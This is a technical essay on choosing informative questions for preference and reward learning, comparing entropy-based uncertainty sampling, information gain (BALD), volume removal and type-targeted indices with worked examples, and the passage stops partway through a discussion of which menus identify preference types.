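1. The expected-utility axiom gives every experiment a number, with zero for an experiment that reveals nothing.
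2. By Structural Invariance, experiments that identify the same sets have the same number. The number therefore belongs to the division of U into sets, and richness ensures that every division has one.
3. Identification Separability makes the number add up across cells. In the example, the total for the two views in C equals the total for the two views in D. Rearranged, this means that the gain from seeing the first half of the menu in detail is the same whether or not the learner also sees the second half in detail.
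4. A theorem by Gilboa and Lehrer (1991), in *The Value of Information*, then guarantees a function ν on sets of utility functions such that the number for any division is the sum of ν(W) over its sets.
5. Dividing ν(W) by the prior probability μ(W) gives the index τ(W). Information Monotonicity implies that splitting a set never lowers the total, which is the condition that information never hurts.

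The argument depends mostly on step 3. In *The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure*, Azrieli and Lehrer (2004) call the corresponding property for noisy signals "independence of irrelevant signals". This means that what a decision-maker loses when several signals are lumped together does not depend on the rest of the information structure.

The theorem does not make the index unique. Under the non-uniform prior from earlier, which gives probability one-half to abc and one-tenth to each other ranking, the answer "a over b" has probability 0.7 and "b over a" has 0.3. The entropy index therefore assigns them 0.51 and 1.74 bits. The entropy of the learner's beliefs falls by 1.01 bits after the first answer and by 0.58 after the second, yet both pairs have an expected value of 0.88 bits. In general, a learner can give each utility function a positive or negative bonus and add the average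 bonus within W to τ(W). If the bonuses average zero under the prior, no experiment's score changes. For example, any pleasure an employer takes in finding that an agent agrees with her should not affect which test she sets, because no test changes how many such agents there are.

Gilboa and Lehrer asked a slightly different question, namely which ways of valuing information could belong to someone who uses it to make a decision. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) restates their answer for finitely many possibilities. The value must add up across sets, and for every set B there must also be a way to divide ν(B) among the members of B so that no subset T gets more than ν(T). The shares correspond to what the best action for B contributes in each case, and an action chosen specifically for T must do at least as well on T.

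This condition is stronger than Payró and Piermont's. For example, suppose only three utility functions are possible, all equally likely. The learner assigns a value of 1 to knowing the true one, −½ to having two left, and 0 to having all three left. A question that separates one utility function from the other two scores ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−½) = 0, so information never hurts and the index is admissible. But these values couldn't come from acting on the answers. The action that was best with all three left is still available with two left. Its average payoff over the three possible pairs equals its original payoff, so it cannot do worse than before in all three pairs, as these values require. For its scores to match some use of the answers, a learner has to impose the stronger condition separately.

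Payró and Piermont also give a version for a learner with no prior. The score becomes Σ ν(W_P), where ν(V) is never more than ν(W) + ν(V∖W). The function ν combines how valuable an answer is with how likely it is, and the two can't be separated using the learner's preferences. Without a prior, the theory can't disregard sets of probability zero, so it disregards sets that the learner never gains from seeing separately. One simple choice is to set ν to 1 for every non-empty set. The score is then the number of answers the learner can tell apart, which is two for "a or b?" and three for a choice from all three options.

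### When the index is entropy

Payró and Piermont show which further axioms lead to the entropy index. They keep the expected-utility axiom, Information Monotonicity and Belief Consistency, and replace the other two principles with stronger ones. The prior must be non-atomic, meaning that it gives no single utility function a positive probability.

Entropic Additivity replaces Identification Separability. When a learner that can already identify a set W becomes able to split it further, the score should rise by μ(W) times the value of a separate experiment whose answers have the same probabilities as the parts have within W. For example, "a or b?" is worth one bit. If the learner could also identify the full ranking whenever the answer was a, it would split a set of probability one-half into three equal parts. A question with three equally likely answers is worth 1.58 bits, so the total would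 be 1 + ½ × 1.58 = 1.79 bits.

Symmetry replaces Structural Invariance. It requires the learner to prefer experiments whose answers are closer to equally likely. As printed, it compares two experiments that each have n possible answers. The first is at least as good as the second if each of its answer probabilities is at least as close to 1/n as the corresponding probability in the second.

Symmetry is too strong when a question has three or more answers. Suppose one experiment has answer probabilities of 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133, and another has 0.233, 0.233 and 0.533. In both, two answers are 0.1 away from one-third and the third is 0.2 away, so the axiom applies in both directions and requires the learner to be indifferent between them. But the entropies are 1.43 and 1.46 bits, so a learner that uses the entropy index prefers the second experiment and violates Symmetry. If the axioms are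 taken literally, only a learner that is indifferent between all experiments satisfies them all.

The theorem is easy to repair because its proof uses only two consequences of Symmetry: experiments with the same answer probabilities have the same value, and an even split is best for a given number of answers. Entropy satisfies both, so the result holds if they replace the printed axiom. The problem doesn't affect two-answer questions, because two probabilities that add up to 1 are always equally far from one-half, and entropy falls as that distance grows.

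Payró and Piermont have their own reservation about Symmetry. Suppose one question has two equally likely answers and another has answers with probabilities of three-quarters and one-quarter. The even question always rules out half of the prior probability. The uneven one usually rules out only a quarter but sometimes rules out three-quarters. Entropy always favours the even question, which amounts to a particular attitude to risk, and they do not think normative argument alone can justify that attitude. They are right, because a learner that can use an answer only if it leaves at most a quarter of the prior probability also has an admissible index, which gives the uneven question 0.25 and the even one 0.

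### Older theories of experimental design

Statisticians had scored experiments by expected value for decades before this. In 1956 Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to define the information an experiment provides, given a prior over the unknown quantity. When answers are free of error, his measure is the score under the entropy index. He intended it for experiments whose aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes the measure as widely used in optimal design.

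In 1961, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer started from decisions instead. As Gil, Garrido and Gil (1987) describe the set-up, a decision-maker has a prior over the state of the world and a payoff for each action in each state, and she may choose one of several experiments before acting. An experiment's value, which is its score under the decision index, is how much it raises the expected payoff of her best action.

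Morris DeGroot brought the two approaches together in 1962. He scored an experiment by how much it was expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty, and allowed many measures of uncertainty besides entropy. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, defines an uncertainty function as any function that is non-negative, continuous and concave. Concavity ensures that information never raises uncertainty on average. DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* (1984) makes the link to decisions explicit. Every decision problem gives rise to a convex function of the learner's beliefs, and every suitably regular convex function comes from some decision problem. If the decision is to guess an unknown value, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, this function is the probability of the most likely value, which is the index in the last column of the table of experiments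 above.

Lindley's contrast between knowledge and decisions is less sharp than it sounds. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that any concave measure of uncertainty that is zero when the learner is certain equals the expected loss from not knowing the answer in some decision problem. Entropy is one such measure, so a learner that minimises entropy behaves as if it faced a particular decision, whether or not it has one to make.

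Information Monotonicity dates back at least to the early 1950s, when David Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as useful as another in every decision problem exactly when its results, with some added randomness, can simulate the other's. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds that DeGroot's approach gives the same ordering if one experiment counts as better only when it lowers expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty. When answers contain no errors, one experiment is at least as useful as another exactly when each of its cells lies within one of the other's cells.

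Payró and Piermont describe their theory as the axiomatic foundation that this literature lacked, which is partly true. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, had already required that a measure of information be a real number, assign zero to an experiment that reveals nothing, and respect Blackwell's ordering. Ginebra also considered requiring the value of a lottery over experiments to be the average of their values, but decided against it because it would exclude measures based on worst-case loss. Payró and Piermont's expected-utility axiom imposes exactly that requirement. The additive formula was also already in Gilboa and Lehrer's work, as a description of how a rational decision-maker values information. Payró and Piermont add a derivation of it from preferences between experiments on a person's choices, for a learner who need not have any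 decision in mind.

The learner still has to supply the index. Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) points out that the textbook procedure asks scientists for a utility function over their results, though they typically have no clear idea of one. It may be easier to infer the function from comparisons between experiments. Whitmeyer's *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (2024) shows that if only finitely many actions are ever worth taking, a finite number of well-chosen comparisons reveals those actions and the beliefs at which each is best. Rankings alone do not determine the decision-maker's utility function, but a few statements of how much better one experiment is than another do, except for a part of the payoff that no action affects. A developer who cannot write down τ could therefore compare some sample questions and recover an index from those comparisons,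 provided that there is a decision behind them.

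## When the two rules agree, and how noisy answers separate them

A learner that isn't gathering preferences for a particular decision often uses the entropy index. If the respondent also never makes mistakes, that learner asks the same questions as one that uses uncertainty sampling.

### Error-free answers

The respondent gives answer P exactly when their utility function lies in W_P, so the learner predicts that answer with probability μ(W_P), or p for short. Under the entropy index the answer is worth −log₂ p. The query's expected identification value is therefore

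F = Σ τ(W_P) μ(W_P) = −Σ p log₂ p

and this is the entropy of the predicted answer, one of the three scores that uncertainty sampling uses.

The agreement also holds for later questions. Suppose earlier answers have narrowed the utility function to a set V, and the next answer narrows it to W. The index rises from −log₂ μ(V) to −log₂ μ(W), an increase of −log₂ μ(W | V). The rest of the derivation is the same, with the posterior in place of the prior.

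The two rules agree only when uncertainty sampling averages over the posterior. A learner that keeps a single utility function and assumes error-free answers predicts every answer with certainty, so it gives every query an entropy of zero and cannot rank them.

With three or more possible answers, the agreement also depends on which score the learner uses. Least confidence, 1 − p₁, ranks questions by the largest share of the prior that could remain, as did the cautious learner who violated Identification Separability. No identification index reproduces it. Margin has a worse problem, because it violates Information Monotonicity. A question with two equally likely answers has a margin of zero, the most uncertain value possible. If the learner could also tell apart two parts of one answer, with probabilities of one-third and one-sixth, the margin would rise to one-sixth, and the question would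 look less worth asking although its answers reveal more. For pairs, all three scores give the same order, so the agreement holds for any of them.

### Subtracting the respondent's own uncertainty

Once respondents make mistakes, the learner may be unable to predict an answer either because it doesn't know the utility function or because the respondent would not answer the same way twice. Uncertainty sampling counts both. Lindley's measure counts only what the answer reveals about the utility function. With u for the utility function and q for the answer, it is

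gain = H(u) − E[H(u | q)]

or the entropy of the learner's beliefs now, minus their expected entropy after the answer.

This form is hard to compute. The learner would have to update its beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate query, then measure the entropy of each resulting posterior, which may cover thousands of parameters. For the 24 million pairs in Asghari and colleagues' set-up, that means 48 million updates to choose one question.

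Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by rearranging the formula. The joint entropy of u and q is H(u) + E[H(q | u)], and it is also H(q) + E[H(u | q)]. Setting the two equal gives

gain = H(q) − E[H(q | u)]

Here H(q) is the entropy of the average prediction, which is the uncertainty-sampling score. E[H(q | u)] is the average entropy of the predictions under each possible utility function, a measure of how unsure the respondent would be. Both terms concern only the answer, which for a pair has two possible values, and the learner can compute them from its current beliefs. Houlsby and colleagues called the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it favours queries on which the possible utility functions give confident but conflicting predictions.

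The two rules can disagree only when some questions are harder to answer than others. If a respondent presses the wrong button 10% of the time whatever the options are, E[H(q | u)] is 0.47 bits for every query, so subtracting it leaves the ranking unchanged. Under the Bradley–Terry model, questions nearly always differ in difficulty, because the error rate depends on the gap between the two utilities.

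For pairs, Houlsby and colleagues derive an approximate formula that needs no sampling. It assumes that the learner's beliefs about the utility gap follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and it replaces the logistic function with the similar cumulative normal curve. When m is zero the average prediction is 50%, and the formula reduces to

gain ≈ 1 − C / √(s² + C²)

where C is about 1.04. A pair that the learner knows to be tied has s = 0 and scores zero. With s = 1 the gain is 0.28 bits, and with s = 3 it is 0.67. Uncertainty sampling gives all three pairs one bit.

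In the experiments in "Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning", choosing items by entropy alone did badly on an artificial data set with a block of noisy items on the decision boundary, but matched BALD on one without noise. It also did as well as BALD on many of the real data sets, which the paper takes as a sign that they contained little noise. Over all the classification data sets, BALD needed the fewest labels on average to reach 97.5% of the accuracy available from the whole pool. BALD sometimes did poorly on the first few labels, when the model had too little data to fit well, so the paper suggests picking those few at random.

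### Three queries about four utility functions

In the following example, the learner considers four utility functions equally likely. The second column gives the probability that the respondent picks the first option under each function.

| Query | Predictions | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
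| 2 | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 95%, 95%, 95%, 5% | 72.5% | 0.849 | 0.286 | 0.562 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks queries 1 and 2 tied for first and query 3 last, while information gain ranks query 3 first and query 1 last. A learner that used uncertainty sampling and broke the tie in favour of query 1 could keep asking it until the budget ran out and learn nothing.

After either answer to query 2, two of the utility functions have a probability of 45% each and the other two have 5% each. Query 3 splits the functions less evenly, because only one of them favors the second option. The respondent has a 27.5% chance of picking that option, which would raise this function's probability from 25% to 86%. If the respondent picks the first option, its probability falls below 2% and the other three have about 33% each.

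If the answers contained no errors, query 2 would be better under both rules, with 1 bit against 0.81. Query 3 narrowly overtakes it because its answers are more reliable. If the answers to query 2 were 91% reliable instead of 90%, query 2 would have the higher gain again. A learner that ranks queries by gain therefore needs a good model of how often people make mistakes, at least when two queries are this close. To reject query 1, the learner only needs to know that no utility function it considers possible favours either option.

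Ginebra requires a measure of information to give an uninformative experiment a score of zero. Predictive entropy does not meet this requirement as a measure of information about utility, because it gives query 1, which is uninformative about utility, the highest score a pair can have.

### Treating the error as something to identify

Payró and Piermont's model does not directly cover these queries. Under Bradley–Terry, every answer is possible under every utility function, so each answer leaves the whole set U. The model requires the sets identified by different answers to overlap with probability zero, but here they are all the same set. Applying the formula anyway would give every query a score of zero, because τ(U) = 0. A noisy answer shifts probability among the utility functions, but the index assigns values only to sets.

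The model can accommodate noisy answers by treating the respondent's random error as one of the unknowns. Suppose a number e is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before the respondent answers. The respondent picks x if e is less than P(x over y), the probability of that choice under their utility function, and y otherwise. If that probability is 0.9, for example, they pick x whenever e is below 0.9.

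The pair (u, e), which we call an enlarged type, determines the answer completely, so the sets of enlarged types that produce different answers to a question no longer overlap. The enlarged type needs a separate e for each time the learner asks a question. With only one e, a respondent would always give the same answer to a repeated question, even if the first answer was a mistake.

The learner wants to know about u and has no use for e. Its index is therefore the fall in entropy about utility alone:

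τ(W) = H(u) − H(u | W)

where H(u | W) is the entropy of the learner's beliefs about u, given that the enlarged type is in W. This index meets both of Payró and Piermont's conditions. Learning nothing is worth zero. Splitting a set never hurts on average, because the beliefs before the split are a weighted average of the beliefs after it, and averaging beliefs never lowers entropy below the average of their entropies. If W_q is the set that answer q identifies, the query's score is

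F = Σ μ(W_q) [H(u) − H(u | W_q)] = H(u) − E[H(u | q)]

which is the information gain. So information gain is an expected identification value.

If the learner applies the ordinary entropy index, −log₂ μ(W), to enlarged types, the expected identification value becomes H(q), the uncertainty-sampling score, by the same derivation as in the error-free case. This index gives information about the error e the same weight as information about the utility function u. The answer to query 1 scores a full bit, though the learner finds out only whether e was above or below one-half. The answer to query 3 gives 0.562 bits about u and 0.286 bits about e.

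Both rules therefore satisfy Payró and Piermont's axioms and differ only in which information they assign value to. The choice between them is easy when the learner's aim is to find out what someone wants, because e affects only one answer.

The construction shows that the axioms allow information gain but don't require it here. Payró and Piermont's theorem assumes that every division of the types has an experiment that identifies it. This assumption fails because no single Bradley–Terry question can divide enlarged types by utility function alone.

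Houlsby and colleagues reach a similar result from the opposite starting point. They separate the parameters of interest from "nuisance" parameters and give a formula for the information gained about the parameters of interest alone. If e is the nuisance parameter, their formula reduces to ordinary BALD. They intended the method for settings of the statistical model, such as how smooth it assumes a function to be. It would also suit other things that affect the answers but that the learner does not need to learn, such as how careful a respondent is.

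### Volume removal in robotics

Robotics researchers long used a different score, volume removal. After an answer, the learner updates its probabilities without rescaling them to add up to 1, and the volume removed is the amount by which their sum falls short of 1. If p is the average predicted probability of an answer, that answer removes 1 − p, and the expected volume removed is 1 − Σ p².

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) uses an earlier form of the score, which is the smaller of the volumes that the two possible answers would remove. This equals 1 − p₁, the least-confidence score. Both forms depend only on the average prediction, so for pairs they rank queries exactly as uncertainty sampling does when it averages over the posterior.

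When answers are error-free, the expected volume removed is an expected identification value with τ(W) = 1 − μ(W), the share of the prior that an answer rules out. When answers can contain errors, it has the same weakness as uncertainty sampling. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query whose options are all identical gets the highest possible score. Their printed proof averages the squares of the individual predictions, whereas the formula they compute squares the average. Under the printed version, an error-free split would score zero. The result is still correct, because identical options make every answer equally likely on average. They suggest that volume removal worked in practice because the search for the best query usually stopped at a local optimum, which was more informative than the global one.

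In one example of the problem, a household robot has to learn how fast its user would like it to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the ideal. Volume removal picks a query that splits the range in half, such as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which the user can hardly tell apart.

Suppose that each metre per second away from the ideal lowers utility by 1 and that the user answers according to Bradley–Terry. The user then picks the better of 4.9 and 5.1 only about 55% of the time, and the answer provides 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2 and 8 splits the range at the same point and has the same average prediction of 50%, but it provides 0.76 bits, over a hundred times as much.

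Information gain favours easy questions without needing a separate term for ease, because E[H(q | u)] is small when the respondent would be sure of the answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, robots learned faster with information gain than with volume removal, and people found the information gain questions easier, both in simulation and with a real robot. A longer account, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), adds that the two scores take about the same amount of computation. The library *APReL* (2021) offers both, and its documentation reports that robots learned more efficiently when people could also answer "About Equal".

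In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues describe information gain as the state of the art. It had beaten volume removal at both recovering the true weights and predicting new answers.

### Estimating the gain for a neural network

A learner with a single fitted reward model cannot use information gain. With one model, the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy, so every query scores zero. The learner needs a sample of models from its posterior. If it draws M of them and P_m(q) is the probability that model m gives to answer q, the estimate is

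gain ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_m P_m(q) log₂ [P_m(q) / P̄(q)]

where P̄(q) is the average of the M predictions. The estimate approaches the true gain as M grows. For the earlier ensemble of four that split evenly, it gives 0.71 bits.

The formula is cheap to evaluate, but drawing the models is difficult. A bell curve over the weights of a network needs a covariance for every pair of weights, which comes to 25 million numbers for a tiny network of 5,000 weights. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the problem to 200 dimensions:

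1. They train the reward model on eight answered queries and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. They find the main directions in which the snapshots vary. These define a 200-dimensional subspace of the possible weights.
3. The learner's beliefs are a bell curve over positions in this subspace. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements, updates the curve. It uses only the latest answer, so the learner never has to retrain on the old ones.
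4. To choose a query, the learner draws 100 positions, converts each into a full network and picks the query with the highest estimated gain.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, including robots that run, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. For each task, the learner could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short clips. A simulated respondent answered according to the Bradley–Terry model and was wrong roughly 5–15% of the time. They scored each reward model by the log-likelihood it gave to the answers to 3,000 other queries, and repeated each run with 12 random seeds.

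They also ran four other ways of representing the posterior, and compared asking the query with the highest gain against asking at random. The differences below are in the normalised area under the learning curve:

| Posterior | Advantage of chosen over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
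| Subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (one network with random parts switched off) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Information gain clearly helped three of the five methods, most of all the ensemble. Its advantage for the subspace method was small and not statistically significant. The subspace method beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both used information gain to choose queries. By these averages, it would still have beaten the ensemble by about 0.04 if it alone had used random queries, so it benefited more from a better posterior than from better questions.

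Zhou and Biyik also tried choosing queries by disagreement between the sampled models and by the entropy of the average prediction. Information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy, as one would expect if the respondent's errors matter. Choosing queries by disagreement or entropy, unlike choosing them by information gain, did not help the subspace method or last-layer sampling. However, they report significance tests only for the runs that used information gain.

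A run with chosen queries took 12 minutes using the subspace method, compared with almost six hours using the Laplace approximation and 13 hours using last-layer sampling.

The learner's treatment of errors only partly matches the theory. It scores queries with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which imply more mistakes on close pairs, but its Kalman filter update assumes the same amount of noise in every answer. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to the noise settings, and when they set the assumed noise too low, the model overfitted after a few answers.

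The results were also worse with real people. None of the five methods predicted the answers of a crowd of annotators well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the annotators wanted different things, which a single bell curve cannot represent. It is also unclear whether the method would work for language models. Zhou and Biyik's timing tests used networks with at most about two million parameters, while Asghari and colleagues built their reward model from a language model with nine billion.

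## How partial identification changes the ranking of questions

Information gain ignores the respondent's random mistakes, but it counts everything else that an answer reveals about the utility function, including things the learner has no use for. What it ought to leave out depends on why two utility functions are both still in the identified set. There are three possible reasons:

- The learner hasn't yet asked a question that separates them. After "a over b", both abc and acb remain, and asking about b and c would rule one of them out.
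- No available question separates them. For example, no choice between gambles reveals the scale or origin of the utilities.
- The learner doesn't need to separate them. If it only wants to know the respondent's favourite option, abc and acb are equivalent.

All three count as partial identification, but another question is worth asking only if it can separate some of the remaining utility functions and the learner has a use for the distinction. Economists use the word "type" for a group of utility functions that the learner has no reason to tell apart.

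### Differences that no comparison can reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which differences between reward functions stay hidden even with unlimited data. They treat the data as a function f of the true reward function. Another function, g, gives whatever the learner will compute from the reward function, such as the best way for a robot to act. Reward functions that produce identical data form an f-group, and those that give the same output under g form a g-group. The data are sufficient for that computation exactly when every f-group lies inside a single g-group.

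In their setting, an agent moves from state to state and receives a reward for each move. The value of a path is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. Respondents compare whole paths or short stretches of them. No answer can reveal the reward for an impossible move, since no path contains it.

A less obvious gap comes from potential shaping, which assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. For example, a robot can reach its charging dock through the kitchen or the hall, and γ is 0.9. Under one reward function, moving from the kitchen to the dock earns 10, entering the hall earns 5, and the other moves earn nothing. The kitchen route is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the hall route 5. A second reward function adds shaping to the first, with a potential of 10 for the kitchen and zero for every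 other state. Entering the kitchen now earns 9 and moving from there to the dock earns nothing, so the routes are still worth 9 and 5.

These reward functions differ in what they imply the respondent likes. A comparison of first steps can distinguish them, but no comparison of whole routes can. The original function gives a reward of 5 for entering the hall and 0 for entering the kitchen, while the shaped one gives 5 for the hall and 9 for the kitchen. The short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people can therefore distinguish reward functions that complete episodes cannot.

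Skalse and colleagues prove what several kinds of comparison leave open, even with unlimited answers:

| Comparisons | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Any stretches of behaviour, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Whole paths, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | Rewards for moves the agent can never reach, and potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential |
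| Gambles over whole paths, no mistakes | The same, plus the scale of the rewards |
| Any stretches of behaviour, no mistakes | Rewards for impossible moves, the scale, and in some environments everything except which rewards are zero and how the rewards rank |

The respondent's mistakes help, because how often someone picks the worse option shows how close the two options are. Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on the exact form of the mistakes and on seeing each pair often enough to measure the choice probabilities. It also assumes that the learner knows how consistent the respondent is. Otherwise the learner cannot recover the scale of the utilities, since a careless respondent with large utility gaps can give the same answers as a careful one with small gaps.

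Reward models for language models are also only partially identified if they learn only from comparisons of replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the reward model's predictions about those comparisons stay the same. This is harmless when choosing between replies to that prompt. But a developer who compared scores across prompts to find the prompts that the language model handles badly would be relying on differences that the training comparisons had not constrained.

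Hidden differences of this kind do not change how information gain or uncertainty sampling ranks the available questions. Both depend only on predicted answers, so reward functions that make the same predictions for every query count as one. These differences do distort a ranking based on the rewards themselves. If one reward model scores every reply to a prompt 5 points higher than another does, their raw scores differ but their predicted answers are the same. A learner that chose questions by differences in raw scores would keep returning to that prompt without ever resolving the difference. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by measuring the variance of the predicted choices.

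A badly chosen score can also leave parameters unidentified when other questions would have identified them. *Properties of using Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments* (2020) shows that, for a broad class of models, maximising the expected Fisher information gain can produce a design that cannot identify the model's parameters. The score sums the information about each parameter, so a design can score well by providing a lot of information about one parameter and none about another.

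Whether a hidden difference matters depends on g. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute the best policy in the environment they came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they show only which outcome is better, and when outcomes are random the best policy also depends on how much better it is. Moving to a new environment is riskier, since transitions that were impossible in training may become possible. The problem is worse for a learner that watches demonstrations instead of asking for comparisons, because for actions whose consequences differ between the two environments, its data are compatible with any expected reward in the new one.

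More answers of the same kind cannot close such gaps. The learner needs a different kind of question or data from a second environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always leaves less unknown than either source alone, unless one already reveals everything the other does.

### Differences that do not matter

An example with three options shows how a learner can waste a question on a distinction it has no use for. The respondent makes no mistakes, and the learner wants to know only whether a is their favourite. It starts with these probabilities:

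| abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

There is a 70% chance that a is best, which leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty about the aim.

Uncertainty sampling asks about b and c. The respondent is equally likely to pick either, so the answer has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. But neither answer changes the probability that a is best. If the respondent picks b, the remaining rankings are abc, bac and bca, and the probability is 0.35/0.50, or 70%. If they pick c, it is also 70%.

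Asking about a and b would reduce the uncertainty about whether a is best from 0.881 bits to an average of 0.265, a gain of 0.616 bits. The answer "b" would remove that uncertainty entirely, and "a" would raise the probability that a is best from 0.70 to 0.70/0.75, or 93%. The question looks less attractive under uncertainty sampling because the learner can predict the answer "a" with 75% confidence, which makes the entropy of the answer only 0.811 bits.

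Switching to expected identification value does not help if the learner keeps the entropy index, which ranks error-free questions as uncertainty sampling does and so also picks b and c. What the learner needs is an index that measures uncertainty about the type:

τ(W) = H(t) − H(t | W)

where t is the type, here "a is best" or "a is not best". This has the same form as the index that produced information gain, with the type in place of the utility function, and it meets Payró and Piermont's conditions for the same reason. The answer "a over b" is worth 0.528 bits and "b over a" is worth 0.881. Weighting them by their probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.616.

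The entropy of an error-free answer always divides into information about the type and information about differences within types:

| Question | Entropy of the answer (bits) | About whether a is best | About anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| b or c? | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| a or b? | 0.811 | 0.616 | 0.195 |
| a or c? | 0.811 | 0.616 | 0.195 |
| a, b or c? | 1.181 | 0.881 | 0.300 |

Payró and Piermont's index for testing a hypothesis, which counts only answers that settle it, also ranks the pairs correctly. The pair (a, b) scores 0.25 and the pair (b, c) scores zero.

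Using the wrong index adds a quarter of a question on average. If the learner first asks about a and b, it finishes after that question a quarter of the time, and otherwise needs only one more, about a and c. If it first asks about b and c, it always needs a second question, although it can use the first answer to choose which one.

The waste can be far greater with more options. A uniform prior over the rankings of 16 replies has an entropy of 44 bits, but only 4 of those bits concern which reply is best. If a learner needs to identify only the best reply, the entropy index does not prioritise those 4 bits over the other 40.

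The remedy also works when answers contain mistakes. The learner's score for a query is then

gain about the type = H(q) − E[H(q | t)]

The second term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the type. It includes uncertainty from the respondent's mistakes and from every irrelevant difference in utility. Even if the learner knows whether a is best, both answers to "b or c?" are equally likely, so the learner subtracts the whole bit. Houlsby and colleagues' formula for nuisance parameters includes the same subtraction.

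### Which types a set of menus can identify

In the table, asking for a choice from all three options settles whether a is best, but it also reveals 0.300 bits about the order of b and c. *Constrained preference elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2021) shows that no set of menus can reveal only whether a is best if the learner sees every choice, because any menu splits the four rankings in which a is not best. For example, the pair a and b separates cab from the other three, and the full menu separates the rankings with b on top from those with c on top.

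Asking "Is a your favourite?" would avoid the extra information, but economists usually pay subjects with the options themselves to give them a reason to tell the truth. Suppose a respondent who says "yes" receives a, and one who says "no" receives b or c with equal probability. A cautious respondent who ranks b first, a second and c last may falsely say "yes" to avoid the risk of getting c. Azrieli and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make the truth the best answer for every respondent only if some list of menus identifies exactly the types in question. When such a list exists, the experimenter can achieve this by having the respondent choose from every menu, then drawing one menu at random and giving the respondent what they chose from it.

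This result holds whatever respondents believe about the random draw. If they accept the stated probabilities, experimenters can learn more. For instance, they can find out someone's least favourite of three options by asking the person to name it, then giving them one of the other two with equal probability. People who rate chatbot replies do not receive the replies as a reward, so the argument about incentives does not apply to them, but the limits on what menus can reveal still apply.

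Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, gives a test for which types a set of menus can identify exactly. It uses a graph, known as the permutohedron, with one point for each ranking. A line joins two rankings if swapping two neighbouring options turns one into the other. With three options the graph is a hexagon that runs abc, bac, bca, cba, cab, acb and back to abc. Each line has its own set of menus that separate the rankings at its ends:

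| Line | Swap | Menus that separate the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| abc – bac | a and b, at the top | {a, b} or {a, b, c} |
| cab – cba | a and b, at the bottom | {a, b} |
| acb – cab | a and c, at the top | {a, c} or {a, b, c} |
| bac – bca | a and c, at the bottom | {a, c} |
| bca – cba | b and c, at the top | {b, c} or {a, b, c} |
| abc – acb | b and c, at the bottom | {b, c} |

The full menu cannot separate rankings that differ only at the bottom, because the respondent would choose the same option under both.

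The learner's task is fairly easy when extra information is acceptable. *Which experiments test a model?* (Kumar, Healy and Leo, 2026) proves that a set of menus reveals the type if and only if it separates the two ends of every line that runs between different types. For the aim "is a best?", there are only two such lines, abc – bac and acb – cab. The table shows that the full menu covers both, as do the pairs {a, b} and {a, c} together. Finding the smallest or cheapest set of menus is then a standard covering problem.

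With the probabilities above, the full menu reveals 0.300 bits more than the learner needs, and the two pairs reveal 0.375 bits more. Both figures assume menus fixed in advance. If the learner instead asks about a and b first, and then about a and c only if the answer is "a", its questions reveal 0.195 unnecessary bits.

Kumar asks for more, namely menus that separate rankings of different types and no others. His condition, face consistency, has two parts when there are three options:

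1. If the learner separates two rankings that differ by a swap at the bottom, it must also separate the two that differ by the same swap at the top. The only menu that does the first job also does the second.
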